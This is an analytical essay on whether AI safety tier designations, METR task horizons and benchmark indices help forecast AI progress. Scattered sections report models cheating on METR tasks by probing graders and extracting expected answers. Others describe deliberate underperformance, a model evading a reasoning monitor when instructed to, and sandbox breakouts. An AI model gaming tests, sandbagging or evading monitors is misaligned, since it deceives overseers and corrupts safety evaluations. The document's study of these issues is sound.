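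Researchers have a strong reason to replace a saturated test, because it no longer distinguishes between models. A top tier may still serve its purpose when many models fall into it, since a company that would apply the same safeguards to all of them gains nothing by dividing them into finer groups. Forecasters would still learn something from the label on a small, cheap model, because they are less sure beforehand which tier it will get.

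## Who can move each signal, and how

A safety tier designation or capability trend can change even when no model has changed, so small differences between models help a forecaster only if the models cause them. Sometimes people distort a signal deliberately, as when a company runs a test ten times and publishes only the best result. More often, the change comes from an honest judgment call. If the notable level is 0.80, someone has to decide whether a score of 0.81 matters, and two sensible people could disagree. A signal also changes when a company rewrites a threshold or a research group replaces its tasks, and keeps the old name in either case.

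An audit can catch distortion but does little about discretion, because an honest auditor may disagree with honest staff. Changing what the signal measures does little harm to readers who have both versions and know when the switch happened. It therefore matters who controls each step.

| Step | Designation | Task horizon | Benchmark index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Developer | METR | Index publisher and test authors |
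| Test | Developer, with experts it chooses | METR, using access from the developer | Index publisher, test authors and developers |
| Judgement | Developer's executives | METR's staff | Index publisher, which picks the tests and formula |
| Publication | Developer | METR, sometimes after the developer's review | Index publisher |

A developer controls every step of a safety tier designation. It has much less control over a model's task horizon, but it trains the model and decides whether METR gets early access.

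### Rewriting the policy

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, critics accused it of abandoning that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, since the October 2024 revision had turned the levels into sets of safeguards. It added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the new policy didn't include. Anthropic's main list of policy changes did not mention the dropped commitment, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

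Anthropic could also have argued that the promise did not yet apply, because it was only treating Opus 4 as if it needed ASL-3. Under that reading, the promise would barely constrain the company, since the company itself decides when a model has reached a level.

The critics were right that Anthropic dropped the commitment, but it did so in a public document seven months before the launch, so this looks more like a change of definition than a deception. Still, if Anthropic had fixed the warning-sign tests in advance, forecasters could have checked what it meant when it ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4, and decided beforehand how much an ASL-4 announcement should change their forecasts.

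Critics also noticed that Anthropic had loosened its security requirements about a week before the launch. Under the policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed such changes and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so nobody outside Anthropic's governance had a vote.

In April 2025, OpenAI split up the Model Autonomy category in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. AI self-improvement became a category with High and Critical levels. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, became a "research category" with no levels of its own. This matters for timelines because long-range autonomy is the ability in OpenAI's policy that most resembles METR's task horizon, so the change removed the most useful tier for comparing the two signals.

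The same framework's section on "marginal risk" allows OpenAI to reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause can change what OpenAI does about a High model but not what counts as one, so a forecaster who reads only the tier would see no difference.

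### What a tier costs and what it earns

One argument for trusting designations is that they are expensive. Economists call an action a costly signal if it convinces people because someone without the quality it is meant to show wouldn't find it worthwhile. A ten-year guarantee on a fridge signals that the fridge is reliable, since the guarantee would ruin a company whose fridges break after two years.

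Safeguards have drawbacks for a developer. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that the cybersecurity safeguards on the Sol model block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and admits that they get in the way of harmless users. OpenAI also spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which at an assumed price of $1.50 an hour cost about $1 million, a small amount for a company of its size. Delay would probably cost more. Under the April 2025 framework, a Critical finding required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

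But a high tier also advertises a powerful product. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI calls the models "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability" and argues that wide access will help defenders. Both points are relevant in a safety report, but they could also serve as marketing.

A simple model shows how the two incentives interact. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, A the advertising value of the tier, and H the harm that the safeguards would prevent if the model is dangerous. If the company puts the chance of danger at q, a designation is worthwhile when:

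A + q × H > C, or q > (C − A) ÷ H

Suppose the safeguards cost $30 million and would prevent $300 million of harm if the model is dangerous. If the designation has no advertising value, the company should designate the model once the chance of danger passes 10%. If the designation brings in $15 million of business, that threshold falls to 5%. At $30 million it falls to zero, so the company has reason to designate the model however small the danger. If competition makes delay so expensive that the total cost reaches $150 million, the threshold without any advertising benefit rises to 50%.

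A designation is therefore informative only if it costs the company more than it is worth as advertising, and outsiders know neither figure. Unlike the fridge guarantee, safeguards cost about the same whether or not the model is dangerous. A false claim becomes more expensive than a true one mainly when someone else can test the model and embarrass the company.

Designating another model at the same tier also costs less than designating the first. Anthropic had to add more than 100 security controls for its first ASL-3 model, but it could reuse many of them for the next. A later designation is therefore weaker evidence that the company was worried enough to pay for protection.

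OpenAI is unlikely to have delayed parts of Astra's development and release just to advertise it. Such delays are a reasonably good reason to trust a first designation at a high tier. A company that announces nothing avoids them, so this argument gives no reason to trust its silence. Forecasters should worry more about designations that come late or never than about ones made for publicity.

### Training towards the test

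Developers can't rewrite METR's tasks or Epoch AI's formula, but they can train a model to score well on both. If a company trains on a wide range of programming problems and the model becomes a better programmer, its score should rise. If the model has memorised the answers to a test, its score rises without any improvement in ability. Much training falls between these two cases, using problems that resemble the test's in length, format and marking. The model then improves at the real work, but by less than a reader would infer from its score.

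An index dilutes the effect of training for a single test. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 40 tests, and a company trains for one of them, raising its score from 60% to 95%. In log-odds, the gain on that test is about 2.5. Averaged across all 40, it is 0.06, equivalent to going from 50% to 51.6% on a typical test. If the company trained for all 40, the gain would not be diluted. METR's time horizon has less protection at the long end, where a single task can noticeably change the result.

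Scoring rules can affect a benchmark result as much as training does. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, gives longer answers more chances to earn points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. GPT-5.1 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 64.2 to 55.6 before the adjustment but trailed it by 50.9 to 57.0 afterwards. OpenAI's reason for the adjustment is sensible, and it published both sets of scores and the formula. Someone who saw only one set would misjudge how much the ranking depends on the scoring rule.

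The tester also chooses how long the model may reason and which tools it may use. OpenAI now publishes curves showing how scores change with reasoning effort, which makes it harder to present a run with unusually high effort as normal performance. A model may also underperform on purpose, which would make its measured capability, and any tier that depends on it, too low.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating runs

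The largest known swing in a task horizon came from a scoring decision. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and calculated its horizon three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

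The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings, or 19 months of progress at 129 days per doubling. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) points out that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

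All three ways of counting cheating runs have problems. Counting them as failures probably underestimates the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for cheating. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five working years.

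This can happen without anyone acting dishonestly. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so two careful testers might get different rates from the same model.

METR published all three figures and did not consider any of them robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, relying partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. This was reasonable for a risk assessment, but a forecaster shouldn't treat the conclusion as new evidence that progress was on trend, because METR had used the trend to reach it.

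### Outside checks

METR publishes enough data for other people to redo its analysis, as Fithian and ErnestScribbler did, but outsiders can't redo the analysis behind a designation. Publishing every METR task would allow closer checks, though it would also help developers train on the tasks.

Trends also come from more than one group, so a company that inflated its METR time horizon would still have to explain an ordinary score from Artificial Analysis or Epoch AI. This protects better against cheating than against biases the groups share, since they may all favour tasks that are easy to mark.

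Outside reviewers sometimes check the claims behind a designation too. METR concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, and two weeks later OpenAI reported that no GPT-5.6 model had reached even the lower High level. OpenAI's communications and legal staff again had to approve METR's text. METR understood informally that this review was a check for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

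METR got better terms for its assessment of Anthropic in October. It could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers could at least learn whether evidence was missing. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan to go further by giving evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could check a tier decision while the company was making it.

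The law mostly helps with definitions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Such a rule would have made the change to Anthropic's 2023 promise easier to notice. But companies still write the thresholds themselves, and publishing a framework doesn't show outsiders whether the company applied it correctly to a particular model.

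### When a measurement becomes a limit

Companies usually want high scores on capability tests, but they would want lower ones if a high score meant they had to stop development. Safety tiers have always created an incentive to score low because they trigger safeguards, and capability trends would create the same incentive if governments or companies turned them into limits.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed such a limit in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, then over N tokens:

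log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Lower scores are better, and OpenAI's fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Raising e to these powers gives perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, so GPT-6.2 Astra's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the proposal has no first limit or start date. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November. If the score keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the rate since February 2026, OpenAI would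 reach 0.70 around February 2027 and 0.68 around the end of March.

Perplexity has some advantages as a limit, because it gives one number for a wide range of abilities, doesn't saturate as easily as an ordinary benchmark, and is available before the later stages of training. But companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its scores per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,200 units. One company divides the passage into 1,500 tokens and gets 0.80, while the other divides it into 2,000 and gets 0.60. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company.

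Dividing the total error by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also have to use the same text. OpenAI took its test sample from its own code, which its rivals can't see. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI also admits the sample is small, but still thinks perplexity is useful for tracking one company's models over time.

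Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own scores. He called pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as a limit, the most obvious being that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese account of the essay, gives these figures for OpenAI's models.

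| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Loss can also fall faster without a capability index rising faster. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's loss fell faster this year, but METR found no matching acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

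Kaplan also objects that companies could easily make their loss look worse, for example by changing how they end pretraining. Customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss, and later training could produce an equally good product. Making a finished model score badly on a capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. This argument is strong for public models but weaker for a model that a company keeps for its own research, which it could test at a low-effort setting and use at a higher one.

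A limit on pretraining might also push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where models can learn bad behaviour from faulty rewards. Kaplan offers some early evidence that this would be less safe. Among four Claude models that went through later training at the same time, those with stronger pretraining behaved slightly better in an automated audit, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so its score may understate its misbehaviour.

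Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. But the index in his essay belongs to Anthropic. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes it as a modified version of Epoch's index that uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and can't be compared directly with the public one. Kaplan's charts also show Claude models in their best internal configurations but OpenAI's models in public ones. The ranking of o3 above GPT-4.5 may well be right, but a shared limit would need an index that no competitor controls.

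Training compute thresholds already show how a trigger can stop tracking capability. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use 10²⁶ training operations to identify frontier models, but Anthropic used fewer to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced. Since June 2026, the company has called for a threshold of 10²⁵, which would cover more models until training becomes more efficient again.

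Using several measurements, as both Pachocki and Kaplan suggest, would make a limit harder to evade. But someone would have to decide what to do when loss has fallen below the limit but the capability index has not risen above it, and the monitoring tests are ambiguous. If the companies made that decision themselves, they would have the same discretion as they do with safety tiers.

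## What non-specialists can read from each signal

Even an undistorted signal can mislead people who don't know how to read it. Outsiders have to notice the signal and understand it, and some also want to use it to settle a question they wrote down earlier. The best-before date on a milk carton is easy to notice, and it settles whether a shop is selling out-of-date stock. But many people think the milk becomes unsafe on that date, when the date is only the producer's estimate of how long the milk will stay at its best.

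People notice both kinds of AI signal, but understanding them is harder. Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement in May 2025 got coverage from *TIME* magazine and from Techzim, a technology site in Zimbabwe. METR's chart is at least as well known. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

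### "Reached ASL-3" and "treated as ASL-3"

Anthropic called its new safeguards for Claude Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional". It did not yet know whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold, and that uncertainty is hard to convey in a headline.

Some news reports implied that Claude Opus 4 had passed the capability threshold for ASL-3, and others that it had not. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) described ASL-3 as a classification of the model and presented the news as a sign of how powerful and dangerous AI had become, though it also quoted Anthropic as saying it could not "clearly rule out" the danger. Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025) distinguished adopting ASL-3 as a precaution from finding that the model needed it, but said Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold, when Anthropic had not determined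 whether it had. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* (2025) also noted that the need for the safeguards was unproven. It called ASL-3 the company's "highest-tier" protocol, which was true only of the tiers in use, since Anthropic had also considered ASL-4 and ruled out the need for it.

People who followed the policy closely could still find the designation confusing. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely (2025) wrote of Opus 4 "reaching ASL-3" and in the next sentence reported that Anthropic had not decided whether the model needed ASL-3. A reader commented that they were slightly confused about how the company distinguished the two. The answer affected whether Anthropic had broken its promise about ASL-4.

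Anthropic caused some of this confusion by changing the label's meaning from a level of danger to a set of safeguards. Opus 4 had the ASL-3 safeguards, but nobody knew whether it had reached the ASL-3 level of danger.

### Three bets on one announcement

On the prediction site Manifold, people bet play money on questions, and each question's creator decides how it resolves. At least three questions there depended on the ASL-3 announcement.

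*The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3* was a bet on whether misuse or autonomy would be the reason a model first qualified. Settling it required a clear disclosure that Anthropic had found that a model qualified. When a user asked whether the May announcement was enough, the bet's author called the case "a bit dicey" but decided it wasn't, because Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. The bet was still open in October 2025, when traders put the chance that misuse would be the reason at 90%.

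*Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* was about to resolve to "yes" the next morning when a user pointed out that Anthropic was not claiming the model was ASL-3. The rules required an announcement "without hedging", so the question's creator held back. The question was also open in October, at 89%.

Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* took the opposite approach. Its rules set a six-month wait after the first disclosure. Its author, who also wrote the misuse question, provisionally accepted the May announcement, which would stop counting if Anthropic later placed Opus 4 at ASL-2. No such news came, and the question resolved on 24 November to "Other", meaning a date outside the quarters listed. Another question stayed open despite the same silence from Anthropic because its rules for silence were different.

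All three questions would have been easier to settle if they had been about whether Anthropic would apply ASL-3 protections to a model, which it did on 22 May 2025. A designation is good evidence of what a company does, but much weaker evidence of what its model can do.

### Astra and the "AGI era"

A newcomer won't know what "ASL-3" means but will know to look it up. OpenAI's "Critical" is an ordinary word, so readers may think they already understand it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, readers also had to distinguish the Critical rating from a much bigger claim made the same day.

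That claim came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Reporters disagreed about whether this was the company's view or his own. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company said Astra probably marked the onset of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI, but that Brockman personally thought "we're there".

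The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also called Astra OpenAI's "first Critical-rated cybersecurity model". Both parts are accurate, and TechSpot didn't write that one followed from the other, but someone who read only the headline could easily take the rating as official confirmation of AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while the rating covers only cybersecurity. The headline of a Japanese report, ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), was harder to misread because it gave the cybersecurity rating and the limited release without mentioning AGI.

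### A threshold met without a model

In November 2026, Anthropic made two statements that look contradictory. On 9 November, it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold for automated AI research. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains how the system card and the statement to investors can both be true. The system card is about one model, while the statement is about the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The policy counts a doubling of progress that Anthropic either observes or expects. A headline saying that Anthropic had met its threshold for automated research would therefore be correct, but many readers would conclude that Claude could already replace the company's researchers. According to Zinner, the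 system card states that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that.

This threshold matters more for timelines than any weapons tier, but Anthropic made it harder to notice. Anthropic announced ASL-3 on its website, but Zinner found the November decision only in the second amendment to a stock-market prospectus, with no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The amendment doesn't identify the future models or give a date or the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

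The decision has already complicated one forecast. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives a 78% chance that Anthropic will make a formal decision equivalent to ASL-4 before 21 May 2027. The November statement doesn't count, because the question requires either a named model that crosses a threshold or the safeguards for the next tier. FutureSearch warns that Anthropic could introduce those safeguards and call them a policy update, which might leave the question unresolved even if the capability existed.

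### What people read into a task horizon

Task horizons are easier to misread than benchmark index scores. Few people have a view on what 150 points on an index means, but everyone knows what an hour is, so a task horizon seems to need no explanation. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson 2026) argues that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme. It quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx, who told *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph" in a number of ways. The magazine returned to the subject in November 2026 and, according to Newsroom America, reported that people often misinterpret the chart because its measures are complex. Newsroom America's summary describes the chart as showing the length of tasks that models "could successfully complete", but doesn't mention that the success rate is 50%.

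The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take a person. Reading them as how long an agent can run by itself is one of several mistakes METR corrects on its website. The title of Donahue's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, is an example of this misreading. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. A long run also doesn't imply a long horizon, because an agent could run all weekend and achieve nothing.

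Another misreading is that the horizon covers all intellectual work. When METR published the original chart, Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts had applied a result about software to tasks in general, which the paper itself had not done. One of the paper's main authors reported for METR in January 2026 that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. That is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at the recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, such work would be 19 to 24 months behind software. OpenAI now promotes Astra heavily for its computer use, so the gap may have changed since. The same author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when its software horizon was around two hours.

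People also take an eight-hour horizon to mean that AI can do a day's work and therefore a job. METR replies that its times measure how long newcomers take, that its tasks are mostly software, and that most jobs involve dealing with other people. Witkin notes that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. Those models are now old, but Witkin's point about which result readers see first still holds.

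Longer horizons don't reduce human work in proportion. Suppose an agent needs ten interventions of six minutes each on a project. Its successor needs only five, but they take twelve minutes each because the mistakes are more complicated. The person spends an hour on the project both times. It's also unclear what a three-year horizon would mean in practice. METR's tasks involve no conversation with a manager, so we can't infer from them whether such an AI would need the feedback that an employee gets over three years.

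The wording of a bet on a published number can also determine who wins. A bet that GPT-5's horizon had passed three hours would have lost in 2025 and won in January 2026, only because METR changed its tasks. A good bet has to specify the set of tasks, the success rate, and how it will be settled if METR publishes several figures, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of METR's newer results have the same weakness as a safety tier. METR describes recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, a task that needs human graders, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Readers can tell that models have improved, but not by how much unless they know where METR put the bar.

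### Is 50% good enough?

*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, on Gary Marcus's blog, argues that a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks is transformative if a person checks the output before anyone uses it, but a disaster if the output goes straight to a customer. In the second case, the required rate is somewhere between 95% and 99.9%. This is a more useful version of an objection critics often make, that nobody would employ a worker who fails half the time.

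Simple arithmetic supports both halves. Let T be the time a person needs to do the task, c the time needed to check the agent's work, and p the agent's chance of success. If the person redoes every failure, using the agent takes c + (1 − p) × T on average. It therefore saves time when:

c < p × T

At 50%, the agent is worth using on a four-hour task if checking takes less than two hours. Now suppose that nobody checks, and that each failure costs F hours to put right. The agent is then worth using when:

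p > 1 − T ÷ F

If a failure wastes 200 hours, the agent needs a success rate above 98% on the same task. METR's January post also gives 98% or more as the success rate required for tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard.

A model's horizon at such rates is far shorter than the headline figure. The curve worked out earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 gives these values.

| Success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
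|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 98% | 1 minute |

The last rows are only illustrations, because METR's tasks can't support them. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so even a perfect score would barely show that a model's failure rate was below 1%. A perfect score on the 31 long tasks METR had in January 2026 would show only that the success rate was above about 91%. If even 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

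Measuring growth at 50% reliability is sensible because it needs the least data. METR also expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, as those at 50% and 80% have. If so, requiring higher reliability adds a delay. Going from 50% to 98% on 12-hour tasks would take about 9.4 doublings on the Opus 4.6 curve, or 34 months at the recent rate. Whether a forecast of automated research should include that delay depends on the work. A researcher who spots a failed experiment in ten minutes loses little, but an unnoticed fault in a long training run could waste weeks of computation.

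### The typical mistakes

Headlines and comments show which mistakes people make, but not how many people make them. Researchers could measure this by telling half the participants in an experiment that a model "has reached ASL-3" and the other half that its developer "is treating it as ASL-3", then asking both how likely the model is to have the dangerous capability. They could test METR's chart the same way, with and without "50%" and "software" in the caption.

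People who misread a safety designation usually mistake a precaution for a finding, or a rating in one field for a verdict on AI in general. One sentence can correct this, and Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement included one. People who misread a time horizon more often forget its conditions, which is harder to correct because there are several. Someone who remembers the 50% success rate may still forget that the times are for newcomers. Fithian recommends showing diagnostic plots next to each horizon, which would help specialists but probably not people who see a screenshot of the chart on their phones.

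Misreading a safety tier designation can lead a forecaster to count an event that never happened. Applying METR's software time horizon to office work may do less damage, making the forecast dates only a year or two too early.

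## Whether a designation tells forecasters anything the trends do not

A forecaster who has followed the test results for months may read a designation correctly and still learn nothing from it, because it only makes official what they already believed. If that is always the case, only the people who manage risk need to pay attention to designations.

### The redundancy argument

The case for ignoring designations has three premises:

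1. Developers base designations on capability tests.
2. Forecasters already see the results of those tests, or of other tests that measure nearly the same abilities.
3. Whatever else goes into a designation is a judgement about how much risk to accept, which reveals nothing about how fast AI is improving.

If all three are true, a designation adds nothing to a forecast that already uses the trends. The rule for updating on both signals makes this precise. With T for the trend data and D for the designation:

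posterior odds = prior odds × LR(T) × LR(D | T)

LR(D | T) = P(D | T, near) ÷ P(D | T, far)

LR(T) is the likelihood ratio for the trend data, and LR(D | T) is the ratio for the designation after the forecaster has accounted for that data. To estimate the second ratio, the forecaster has to imagine many worlds with the same published measurements as ours and ask whether the company would make the designation more often in the worlds where the milestone is near.

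The hypothetical forecaster from earlier was at 50% after a report on the task horizon. Suppose the company publishes every test score and designates any model that scores above a fixed line. Given the scores, the forecaster thinks a designation is 95% likely whether automated research is near or far, leaving 5% for delays and mistakes. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so the forecast stays at 50%.

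Now suppose the company has also tested an unreleased model and kept the results private. Strong private results make a designation more likely, and they are more common if automation is near. The forecaster puts the chance of a designation at 60% if automation is near and 40% if it is far. The ratio is 1.5, so a designation raises the forecast from 50% to 60%. If the company instead announces that the model is below the threshold, the ratio is 40% ÷ 60%, or 0.67, and the forecast falls to 40%.

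The redundancy argument is therefore a claim that the ratio is always 1. Private information can change the ratio only if it is related to timelines. For example, if a company designated a model because its lawyers were worried, learning this private reason wouldn't help outsiders predict when research will be automated.

### What forecasters can't see

Developers base designations mostly on capability tests. In the clearest exception, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model before it had finished testing Claude Opus 4, which made the resulting designation less informative.

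The claim that forecasters already see the results is much weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from 41 real bugs in the company's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to fixing 32 of them. Fixing such bugs is close to the work that forecasters of automated research care about, but nobody outside OpenAI can run the test. OpenAI published the score, but it chose when to do so and could have kept the score private.

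Public benchmarks also cover some dangerous skills poorly. Practical laboratory knowledge is hard to test with questions on a screen, and a good test of biological design needs experimental results that no model has seen in training. OpenAI now tests biological design with unpublished data from outside scientists. On one protein-design test, Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, both below the 0.600 that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. Astra improved on Sol in two other design tests, though only slightly in one, while its cybersecurity results rose sharply. An overall index would average out these differences. The differences matter for forecasts of AI that beats experts at nearly everything, because they suggest the latest gains were concentrated in work a computer can check.

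The remaining judgement often concerns risk more than capability. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology partly because of its score on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, where OpenAI had set a warning level of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly and refused many of the others. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. That is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a dangerous model, but it gives the highest possible score, and a forecaster who wants the most likely score should ignore the adjustment.

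Each premise is true of some designations. In biology there is probably a lot of hidden evidence, but most of it has little to do with automated research. The tests behind a designation for AI self-improvement, by contrast, measure research work directly.

### Thresholds that models have not reached

A company also provides evidence when it announces that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI reported that no GPT-5.6 model had reached High in AI self-improvement, the level at which a model helps each researcher as much as an extra mid-career engineer would. It then reported the same about Astra in September.

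Suppose a forecaster gave a 50% chance that automated research was near, and expected Astra to reach High with 40% probability if it was near and 20% if it was far. The chances of falling short were then 60% and 80%, a ratio of 0.75, so the announcement lowers the forecast to about 43%. This moderate update would be smaller for someone who already knew the debugging score. But forecasters can't tell from the score alone where OpenAI sets the threshold. OpenAI described 78% as below its indicative threshold for High, which shows that it expects a higher score from a model worth an extra engineer.

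However, the statement is hard to reconcile with reports from Anthropic. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI had made their coding about four times as fast. An extra engineer for each researcher would only about double the number of people on a project. Astra also matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index in September. Perhaps OpenAI requires more in practice than its written definition suggests, or Anthropic's internal models were far better than its public ones, or Anthropic's staff overestimated how much AI helped them. Someone who believes the first explanation should hardly lower their forecast, because a model could then help researchers a great deal and still not be High.

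Models may also become better at hiding what they can do. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI asked for this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that Astra held back in its real tests. But the company concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. This makes every announcement that a model is below a threshold weaker evidence of what the model can do, and the same would apply to a low measured task horizon.

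### The evidence behind Astra's Critical rating

Astra's Critical designation for cybersecurity is a good test of the redundancy argument because OpenAI published a lot of evidence with it. The most striking result was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but this was also some of the weakest evidence. Astra reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, and OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw being tested and succeeded by recalling a different known one.

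OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It can't have memorised those two, so finding them is far better evidence of ability than the perfect score. The other results support the same conclusion.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
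|---|---|---|
| Finding and using flaws in real products (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once (Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Breaking out of isolated test environments (OpenAI) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

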